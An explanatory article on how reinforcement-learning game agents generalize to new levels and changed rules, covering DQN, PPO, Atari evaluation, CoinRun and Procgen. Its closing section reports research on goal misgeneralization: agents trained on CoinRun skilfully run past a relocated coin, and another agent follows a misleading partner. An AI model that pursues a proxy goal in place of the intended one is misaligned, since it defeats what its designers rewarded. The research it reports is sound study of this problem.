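# How well game-trained reinforcement learning agents handle new levels and changed rules

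## How game-playing agents are trained and how their generalization is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. The agent acts, receives a number that reflects how well things went, and gradually comes to favour actions that earned more. Games suit this method because they provide a score and a computer can replay them millions of times. Some of the best-known results in artificial intelligence came from this work. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026), and by 2020 agents had passed a human reference score on every game in the standard Atari collection. Yet many such agents fail when a game's levels, colours, speeds or rules differ slightly from those in training. Coping with such differences is called generalization, and a high score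 on the original game is poor evidence of it.

### Learning from a score

The usual example is the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) connected an agent to an emulator, software that imitates the console. At each step the agent gets an observation (the picture on the screen) and picks an action (a joystick move or a button press). The emulator then advances the game and returns a new picture and a reward, the change in the score. The agent is not given the game's rules. It learns a policy, which maps what it observes to its next action.

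Points often arrive long after the move that earned them, sometimes thousands of steps later, so the agent cannot simply chase the next reward. It aims instead at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. Because games and policies can both involve chance, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over many playthroughs. That average covers only situations that the training environment produces, so the objective doesn't reward good play in any others.

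One family of algorithms learns how valuable each action is and then takes the most valuable one. The standard example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues introduced. The network estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. If the estimates are correct, Q(s, a) equals, on average, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. The algorithm stores the latest million frames and learns from random samples of them, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and would skew the learning. The agent also plays random moves to explore, always at first and one time in ten after the first million frames. After ten million frames of training per game, DQN beat all earlier learning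 methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network gives each action a probability, and after a stretch of play the algorithm compares what followed each action with what it had predicted for that situation. The difference is the advantage, A. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. Large updates can wreck a policy that was working, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited the damage with a simple device. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one. Their algorithm, PPO, maximizes the average of

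min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is, say, 0.2. Once a good action is 1.2 times as probable as before, raising it further earns nothing. PPO runs several copies of the game, makes a few passes over the fresh data, and starts again with the updated policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates.

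Both families usually process the screen image with a convolutional network. In the 2013 version of DQN, the program shrinks each frame to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four so that movement is visible. The first layer slides 16 small filters across the stack, each of which responds to one pattern of pixels wherever it occurs. The second layer applies 32 filters to the output of the first, the third combines the results in 256 units, and the final layer has one output for each action. No part of the network stands for a ball, a paddle or an enemy. The network can use any pattern of pixels that predicts reward, even if the pattern is unrelated to what causes the reward.

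### Testing on the training game

For years, game researchers scored agents on the same games they had trained on, although most of machine learning treats testing on training data as a basic error. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) shows why. It introduced a platform that gave researchers dozens of Atari games through one interface, and its aim was to develop general learning algorithms, which need no tailoring to each game. Bellemare and colleagues therefore tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others. On each of those fifty, a new agent trained for 5,000 episodes (an episode is one playthrough) and was then scored on 500 more episodes of the same game. This design tests whether an algorithm can learn a new game, but not whether the resulting policy can play anything unfamiliar.

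Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describe the classical reinforcement learning setting as one where the training and testing environments are identical. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) that this setting hides shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in training but play no causal part in the task. A shortcut that works in training works just as well when the agent is tested on the same game.

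The Atari emulator is almost entirely deterministic. Each game starts in the same state, and the same actions nearly always lead to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorizing a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute, which stores every history of play, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random move to find a better one. In an earlier evaluation, under a different protocol, the Brute had outscored the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

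Their remedy was "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25 percent chance at every time step of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The chance that ten new actions in a row all take effect immediately is 0.75¹⁰, about 6 percent, so a memorized sequence soon stops matching the state of the game. An agent that watches the screen can adjust. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training.

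| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN, but sticky actions eliminated most of the Brute's score. DQN's score hardly changed, which is good evidence that it was responding to the screen but weak evidence of anything more. Sticky actions disturb a game's timing and leave its layouts, colours, enemies and speeds unchanged. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, call the fix superficial for this reason: agents still "perpetually encounter near-identical states". Not everyone has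 adopted sticky actions, either. The platform's current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, lists a 25 percent repeat probability for the recommended version of each game and zero for the version it describes as the most popular.

### Measuring the gap

A stricter test needs held-out levels, which the agent never meets in training. The generalization gap is then

gap = average score on training levels − average score on held-out levels

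In an invented example, three agents play a platform game with a maximum score of 10 points. Agent A averages 9.0 on its training levels and 5.5 on held-out levels, a gap of 3.5. Agent B averages 6.5 and 5.0, a gap of 1.5. Agent C presses buttons at random and averages 1.0 on both, so its gap is zero.

The worst player has the smallest gap between training and held-out scores, so Kirk and colleagues recommend the held-out score as the main measure, with the gap reported beside it. The gap is also misleading when the held-out levels happen to be easier or harder than the training levels. Agent A has a slightly higher held-out score than agent B. But B's training score is a better predictor of how it will do on other levels, so a user who wants to avoid unexpectedly poor results might prefer B.

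Agents can score much lower on new levels even when they have nearly mastered their training levels. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), agents trained on 200 levels scored about 0.9 on them, close to the maximum. For one network design, scores on unseen levels were still about 0.3 lower with images of 48 by 48 pixels, and 0.23 lower with 112 by 112. The higher-resolution images evidently contained detail that helped on new levels, but most of the gap remained.

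All of this assumes zero-shot testing, in which the agent gets no further training on the new material. A policy with a memory may still adjust within an episode because its input includes recent observations, but the network's weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning lets training continue on the new task. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an earlier benchmark built on the video game Sonic the Hedgehog allowed agents unlimited training on the training levels, followed by one million steps of fine-tuning at test time.

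A zero-shot test shows whether the policy already works in the new setting. A fine-tuning test shows whether earlier training helps the agent learn the new task, so its result has to be compared with that of an agent trained on that task from scratch. An agent can fail the zero-shot test and still do respectably after fine-tuning. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) ran both kinds of test in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*.

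### Four kinds of change

"New" can mean a rearranged level, a game with a different goal, or something in between. Kirk and colleagues separate the parts of an environment that can vary: the starting state, how the state appears to the agent, how actions change the state, and the reward. This gives four kinds of change, in rough order of how far they are from training.

The test closest to training uses new levels from the same generator, with the same rules and artwork, so only the layout changes. CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and Procgen, a suite of 16 such games, test this. *Stack more levels* (2026) also tests it, using PPO agents that played Super Mario levels. One agent won 9.1 percent of 1,000 held-out levels after training on 100 levels, and 64.8 percent after training on 50,000. A later CoinRun experiment, which moves the coin from its usual place, is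 a borderline case because the rules are the same but the training generator would never have produced those levels.

The next kind of test changes the game's appearance, such as the color of a car or the background. The correct moves stay the same, so a drop in score means that the policy depended on pixels irrelevant to the task. The altered Atari games include such changes.

Those games also include changed rules or dynamics, such as faster traffic, enemies that stand still and bricks that turn invisible. Playing Hex (in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board) or Go on a board of a different size also counts as a rule change. Failure is harder to interpret in these cases, because the best action may have changed and a person might also need practice. Blüml and colleagues therefore make games easier, so that greater difficulty cannot explain a lower score. Agents that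 work with objects, relations or a learned model of the game face changes to both appearance and rules. The strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2 are harder to classify. Their matches differed mostly in the opponent, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a separate problem, but testing whether an agent would still play well under different match settings would be a test of changed rules.

A new game, with its own goal, objects and perhaps controls, is the test furthest from training. Agents face it when they train on many games and then play an unseen one, or when they play ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. XLand, a three-dimensional world with a vast range of generated tasks, falls between a new game and a change of rules, because each task has its own goal but the physics stays the same.

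Some experiments test agents at several degrees of difference from their training levels. *Odysseus* (2026) trained an agent built on a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) on five levels of Super Mario Land. It then tested the agent from new starting points in those levels, on five unseen levels of the same game, and on all 32 levels of Super Mario Bros. These tests are ordered by how much a person would say has changed, and an agent's scores may not follow the same order.

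### The human-normalized score

Raw points do not compare across games, since a good score is about 30 in one and tens of thousands in another. Atari researchers therefore put results on a common scale:

human-normalized score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Normalized scores set random play at 0 and a reference human at 1, or 100 percent. The human was a professional games tester, according to Kumaran and Hassabis in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015). For Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, *Agent57* (2020) lists 1.7 points for random play, 30.5 for the human and 790.4 for the DeepMind agent of the same name. The agent's normalized score is (790.4 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 27 times the human level.

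"Human level" here means a set of scores from 2015 that is still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), for example, uses them as fixed references for 26 games. These scores are not especially high. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) set them at 100 percent and found that human world records had a median of about 4,400 percent, while Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, had a median of about 200 percent. When they set the world records at 100 percent instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2 percent, and it beat the record in two of 58 games.

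A stronger human reference makes "superhuman" harder to reach, but the human-normalized score still measures performance only on the game the agent trained on. Using the score for an altered game requires a new human reference, because the change may make the game easier or harder for people too. Researchers do not always collect one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reuses the original human scores for every altered game. It assumes that the changes barely affect a human expert, but acknowledges that testing people on the altered versions would be the correct method.

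## CoinRun and Procgen: training on some levels and testing on others

Testing agents on new levels of the same game requires many levels. The Sonic benchmark had only a few, and Cobbe and colleagues recall that agents struggled to generalize from them and that progress was hard to measure. A team at OpenAI solved this with CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level from an integer seed that determines every detail, so researchers can train on as many levels as they like and still have new ones for testing.

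### CoinRun

A CoinRun character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and some obstacles move. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character gets the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 steps. An ideal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level.

The team trained eight PPO agents on sets of different sizes, from 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new random level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played 10,000 episodes on levels outside its training set, with no fine-tuning. The team ran the experiment five times, with new sets each time. Because all the agents trained for the same number of steps, those with fewer levels practised each one more. The ninth agent played about two million different levels, which suggests that an agent with 100 levels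 played each of them about 20,000 times.

The experiment used two convolutional networks, a small one with three convolutional layers that is common in Atari research and a larger 15-layer one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
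| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels and failed on a third of new ones. With 4,000, the larger network, IMPALA, was more than 17 points ahead on new levels. The team reports that agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. That describes the smaller network, whose gap between training and new levels was 11.8 points at 4,000 levels and 1.7 at 16,000. IMPALA's gap was already down to 1.8 points at 4,000.

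The number of training levels that is enough depends on both the network and the game. The same team tested IMPALA, with a memory added, on random mazes in which the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2 percent of those and 87.5 percent of new ones. The gap did not disappear until the training set reached 128,000 mazes.

### Regularization, augmentation and randomness

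Generating more levels is easy in CoinRun but impossible in many other settings, so the team also looked for ways to improve generalization from a small training set. They fixed the training set at 500 levels, kept the IMPALA network, and borrowed several regularization methods from image recognition. Regularization discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training data.

L2 regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. Both noticeably narrowed the gap between scores on training and test levels, but dropout narrowed it less, even though the dropout agents trained for twice as long. Data augmentation alters the images, in this case by covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours so that the network could not depend on any one patch. Batch normalization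 rescales the signals inside the network according to their average and spread in the current batch of data. Data augmentation and batch normalization also raised scores on new levels. But an agent that combined these two methods with L2 regularization did only slightly better than an agent that used one of the three, so the team suspected that all three address similar causes of the gap.

Randomness helped more than any of these methods. In one experiment, the team sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one during training. In another, they raised PPO's entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards the policy for spreading probability across actions. The two gave similar gains. The comparison with L2 isn't quite even, because those agents trained for 256 million steps and the agents in the randomness experiments trained for 512 million. A plausible reason for the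 gains is that random moves, like sticky actions, make a memorized sequence less useful.

Randomness does not reliably help, though. The team had little success combining it with the other methods, and they cite maze experiments by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) in which sticky actions often failed to prevent memorization.

A larger version of IMPALA did even better on new levels. It had five residual blocks instead of three (a residual block is a group of layers whose input is added back to its output) and twice as many filters per layer. Increasing the size further brought smaller gains.

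### Procgen's sixteen games

Because CoinRun is a single, simple game, Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen, a set of 16 games, to find out whether the same patterns hold more widely. Four are platform games: CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper. Three take place in mazes, where the player looks for cheese (Maze), collects keys for coloured locks (Heist) or gathers orbs while avoiding enemies (Chaser). In Miner the player digs for diamonds under boulders that fall once the dirt beneath them is gone. In StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder and Dodgeball the player shoots or throws things. In CaveFlyer the player flies through caves, and Leaper is a version of Frogger. In BigFish the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, and in FruitBot the player steers through gaps in walls and picks up fruit.

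In every game, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from the same 15 actions. The generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. The standard protocol for testing generalization is to train on 500 levels at the hard setting for 200 million steps. A version that needs less computation uses 200 levels at the easy setting and 25 million steps. In both, the test levels are drawn from all those the generator can produce, so nearly all of them are new to the agent.

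Cobbe and colleagues put scores on a common scale so that they could average them across games. A score of 1 is the highest achievable or close to it, and 0 is the score of a policy trained with the screen blanked out. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, this blind policy averages 5, so it finishes half the levels. By that standard, the agents trained on 100 levels did only modestly well when they solved two-thirds of new levels in the earlier version of the game.

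The main experiment repeated the CoinRun design with sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents badly overfit small sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Larger networks again did better on new levels. The small Atari network, which had performed reasonably well on CoinRun, learned almost nothing.

Surprisingly, in many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. In image recognition, adding training data usually lowers the training score, because a larger set is harder to fit. The earlier team had also seen training scores rise with more levels, in a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms. The average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. Over the same range,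 the score on new levels went from 2.2 to 15.2.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum. A large set contains many easy levels, and the skills an agent learns on them help it reach the reward in harder ones. To support this explanation, they hand-picked one difficult level from each of eight games and trained PPO on that level alone. The average score after 200 million steps was zero in all eight games, because random exploration almost never reached a reward. Training on varied levels can therefore help an agent learn a game at all, as well as generalize.

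### A fixed sequence of levels

An Atari agent usually starts every episode in the same place, and sees the later stages of a game only if it survives the earlier ones. Cobbe and colleagues recreated this arrangement in Procgen, at the easy setting. Every episode began on the same first level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next in a fixed order, and the episode ended when it failed. There was no limit to the number of levels, but agents rarely got past the twentieth in any game. For the test, the researchers drew the sequence of levels at random and changed nothing else.

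In most of the games, the agents learned to get through the first several levels during training, which raised their scores. Their scores were far lower on random sequences of levels. Cobbe and colleagues call the training results an "illusion of meaningful progress" and conclude that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

The training in this experiment was especially limited. The agents saw about 20 levels at most, and they practiced far more on the first few because every episode started there. Given the CoinRun results, their poor generalization is unsurprising. But the same conditions are normal in Atari research.

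### Why agents memorize

Memorized play can score well in training, as the Brute did on Atari, but that does not explain why learning agents so often memorize. Two papers from 2021 offer reasons.

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent can do poorly on new levels even if it finds the best possible policy for its training levels. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so following the map is the better policy there. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If that happens more than 5 percent of the time, the robot would have done better to look through the windows, but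 it had no reason to learn that in training.

They then built a guessing game with the same structure. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and picks one of ten labels for it. A correct guess ends the episode. A wrong guess loses one point, and the agent has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures, with data that included every possible guess for each picture. On new pictures it either got the label right immediately or repeated a wrong guess until the episode ended. It had no memory, so the same picture always led to the same action, and it had never needed a second guess in training.

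Suppose that, judging from the training pictures, a new picture is 80 percent likely to be a shirt, 15 percent likely to be a coat and 5 percent likely to be a dress. An agent that always guesses "shirt" makes 20 wrong guesses on one such picture in five, an average of 4 per picture. Switching to random guesses after the first mistake lowers the average to about 1.8. Trying the labels from most to least likely lowers it to 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25. All three strategies are perfect on the training pictures. In the experiment, too, both alternatives beat the DQN policy on new pictures.

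The general argument runs as follows. Let D be everything the agent has experienced in training. Many possible games M are consistent with D and differ only on levels that the agent has not seen. The expected score of a policy π at test time is its average over those games, weighted by how probable each one is given D:

expected test score = E[ score of π in M | D ]

A test episode takes place in one of these games, and the agent cannot tell which. Part of the situation is therefore hidden from it, even when the screen shows everything there is to see. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in which some facts are hidden, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge.

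In such tasks the best policy generally has memory, which lets it use what happens during an episode to rule out possibilities. Without memory, the best policy may have to be random. In the guessing game, it should pick each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's likelihood. In the invented example, that means "shirt" 59 percent of the time, "coat" 26 percent and "dress" 15 percent. This may partly explain why randomness helped in CoinRun. But Ghosh and colleagues also prove that general-purpose randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be about the level in front of it.

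Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which retains any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. After training on 200 levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until the agent was worse than the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this. The evidence is limited to four games, chosen because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test scores in them, and four policies only roughly represent all the games that fit the training data. Four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so some of the gain comes from using several policies.

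This theory shows what an uncertain agent should do, but it doesn't explain why the network relies on details of particular levels. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to the value function, the predicted return that PPO uses to calculate advantages. Most agents compute the value function with the same network that chooses the actions.

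Their example is a pair of Ninja levels that begin with the same arrangement of objects against different backgrounds. In both, the agent should go right, towards the goal, but a PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. The goal is worth 10 points, so with the discount factor of 0.999 usual in Procgen, the correct values at the start are about 9.76 and 9.51. To predict both correctly, the network has to distinguish the levels, which it can do from the background. The features that identify the background then also influence the choice of action, and on a new level they are useless at best.

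Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but played new levels better. This is weak evidence that the two are causally linked, since the number of levels could affect each separately. They found stronger evidence by tracking the predictions through a Ninja level. The prediction of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line as it neared the goal, although the screen alone doesn't show how much of the level is left. This pattern disappeared with 10,000 training levels.

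The best evidence comes from changing the design. Splitting the network in two does not work by itself, because the policy then gets too little useful feedback to learn from images. In Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, the policy network has a substitute task, predicting the advantage of each action. Because the advantage is relative to the agent's usual behaviour, it depends much less on the length of the level. A further version, IDAAC, also trains the policy network not to encode which of two screens came earlier in an episode. The table compares both with other methods on all 16 games, after training on 200 easy levels. PPO's score is set at 100 in each column.

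| Method | Main idea | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-FM | Passes images through a random network layer | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | Limits the information in the network and adds noise | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | Trains on blends of different screens | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| PLR | Replays the levels with most left to learn | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | Augments the images | 118.9 | 139.7 |
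| PPG | Trains policy and value in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Separates policy and value, predicts advantages | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | DAAC, with the order of screens hidden | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels but DAAC beat it on new ones, as one would expect if there is a trade-off between accurate values and generalization. In a control experiment on four games, a separate network predicted values, but the policy network kept predicting them too. This version did worse than DAAC, so DAAC's gain does not come only from having two networks. IDAAC's extra step added just 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical explanation of why predicting advantages helps.

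The table also shows that the choice of regularization matters. Augmentation in UCB-DrAC raised the score on new levels by 40 percent, while the random layer in Rand-FM, also designed to improve generalization, made agents perform worse than those trained with plain PPO.

### Overfitting to the generator

A single program can generate an unlimited number of levels, but only of the kinds it is written to produce. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tested agents on levels from the training generator and on levels people had designed. They used simple versions of four arcade games and trained the agents with A2C, an older relative of PPO.

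Their first results were similar to those from CoinRun. An agent trained on a single human-designed level of Zelda scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. It did worse than random play on three of the other four human-designed levels. With four training levels, the score on the fifth was 1.91.

Next they generated a new level for every episode. In one version of this training, difficulty ranged from 0 to 1 and rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, an agent trained this way won 57 percent of new generated levels at the highest difficulty. An agent trained only at the highest difficulty won none, which again suggests that agents need easy levels to start learning. But neither agent won any games on the five human-designed levels of Frogs.

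Part of the reason is that one of the human-designed levels has a river in the row where the player starts, which the generator never produces. The other four look more like some of the generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain why the agents failed there too. Agents did much better in Solarfox, a game about collecting gems. An agent trained at the highest difficulty scored 32.4 out of a possible 51.8 on generated levels, and between 22 and 44 on human-designed levels with maximum scores between 32 and 70. This was a single training run, but it shows that skills can carry over from generated levels to human-designed ones.

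Procgen's standard test cannot detect this kind of overfitting, because its training and test levels come from the same generator. An agent could score as well on the test levels as on the training levels and still fail on a level the generator would never make, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in an unusual place.

### Pooling, resolution and the random baseline

Some researchers have tried agents that plan with a learned model of the game, but two recent improvements on Procgen came from changing how an ordinary network processes the screen. The IMPALA network detects patterns at each position on a coarse grid, turns the grid into one long list, and feeds that list into a single large layer. In the standard version, this layer contains 84 percent of the network's 626,256 weights. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, became suspicious of the layer after a programming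 mistake shrank it to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well.

Their alternative averages each pattern over the whole screen before the large layer. The layer then receives one number per pattern, which measures how strongly the pattern appears on the screen but not where. The largest version of this network, also called Impoola, scored 17 percent higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35 percent fewer weights.

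Impoola probably does better because it ignores exact positions and so has fewer details to memorize. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the characters across the screen in BigFish, IMPALA's action probabilities changed a great deal and Impoola's much less. The gains were also largest in games with a fixed view. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the character, IMPALA did better at the easy setting, though not at the hard one. Impoola differs from IMPALA in both its number of weights and its sensitivity to position, but a further test points to position as the cause of the gains. When the network averaged over each quarter of the screen separately, which kept some information about position, its results in games with a fixed view fell between those of IMPALA and Impoola.

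*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* combined average pooling with higher-resolution images, using a modified benchmark called Procgen-HD. Its headline gain of 28 percent compares the best Impoola score on new levels, 0.674 with images of 112 by 112 pixels, with the best IMPALA score, 0.527 at 80 by 80. Resolution accounts for only part of that gain. Impoola improved by about 18 percent over its own score at the standard resolution, and some of this came from a wider network. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball, StarPilot, Maze and Heist, and slight in CoinRun. Training at 112 by 112 pixels took about 2.7 times as long as at 64 by 64.

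A score such as 0.674 is an average over many games, so it can hide games in which agents have learned nothing that carries over. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes running a policy that presses buttons at random on the same levels and reporting its score next to the agent's. Keshari did this for eight games at the easy setting, with 200 training levels and 100 held-out ones.

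At test time, a PPO agent can either sample from its action probabilities or always take the most probable action, and researchers often don't state which method they used. In the comparison, the same trained agents averaged 5.93 points on held-out Miner levels when they sampled and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. A researcher could therefore report that these agents scored about five times as high as random play or that they scored below it, depending on the method.

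Sampling is not always better. In FruitBot, taking the top action scored higher in all six runs. Keshari thinks that an agent that always takes its top action may repeat a failing move indefinitely, much as the DQN agent repeated its wrong guess, while an agent that samples would eventually escape. The experiments do not isolate this cause. In an audit of 12 published Procgen codebases, 11 tested agents on held-out levels, and all 11 sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, though nine of them did not set this explicitly in the evaluation code. Earlier results therefore mostly used the same method of choosing actions, and Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong.

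The agents in this study were weak. They trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual 25 million, and averaged only 0.19 on Procgen's normalized scale on held-out levels. Better-trained agents tend to put more probability on their top action, which would make the choice between sampling and always taking that action matter less. Random play is also an easy baseline to beat. In CoinRun, the sampled agents scored 5.72 and random play scored 3.28, but Procgen's blind policy scores 5.

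Longer training did not remove the problem in Heist, the game of keys and locks. Keshari trained additional agents for 25 million steps and also ran more copies of the game in parallel. These agents averaged 6.94 points on the training levels, about twice the 3.54 of random play. On held-out levels they averaged 3.00, slightly below the 3.15 of random play.

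## CoinRun with the coin moved: skilled play towards the wrong goal

Every level of ordinary CoinRun has the coin at the far right, so an agent that looks for the coin gets the same score as one that runs to the end of the level. To distinguish these two behaviors, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place (*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

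The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often went past it to the end of the level, where there was nothing to collect.

A revised version of the paper, published in 2022 with Langosco as first author, called this goal misgeneralization, and later researchers kept the name. It means that an agent stays competent in a new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Koch and colleagues treat an agent as having a goal if that assumption helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not anything inside the network represents the goal.

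An agent that has overfitted in the ordinary way dies or gets stuck on new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) exclude such cases by requiring that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to do the task well. They illustrate the difference with a three-dimensional game in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and kept losing points, scoring far worse than a random policy even though it could observe its own rewards.

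### Why 100,000 levels were not enough

Procgen agents needed at most about 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores, and this agent trained on 100,000. That variety probably taught it to handle unfamiliar layouts, but none of the levels rewarded looking for the coin more than going right.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this argument precise. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can play perfectly for the unintended goal and still do badly on the intended one. Suppose that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing and that scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so

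loss in average training score ≤ α

In ordinary CoinRun, α is zero no matter how many levels the generator produces. If α is 0.01, the agent with the wrong goal is within 0.01 of the best possible score. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may well settle on that agent. The formula shows only that the wrong goal can survive training, so experiments are needed to find out when it does.

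Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin at a random position in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. Agents trained with a larger share were less likely to run to the end of the level without getting the coin, and even 2 percent made a large difference.

The CoinRun researchers did not test moving the coin in between 0 and 2 percent of training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares in simple grid mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, agents kept favouring the corner until about 10 percent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the cheese from the dish in about 1 percent of levels was enough to stop agents favouring the dish. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

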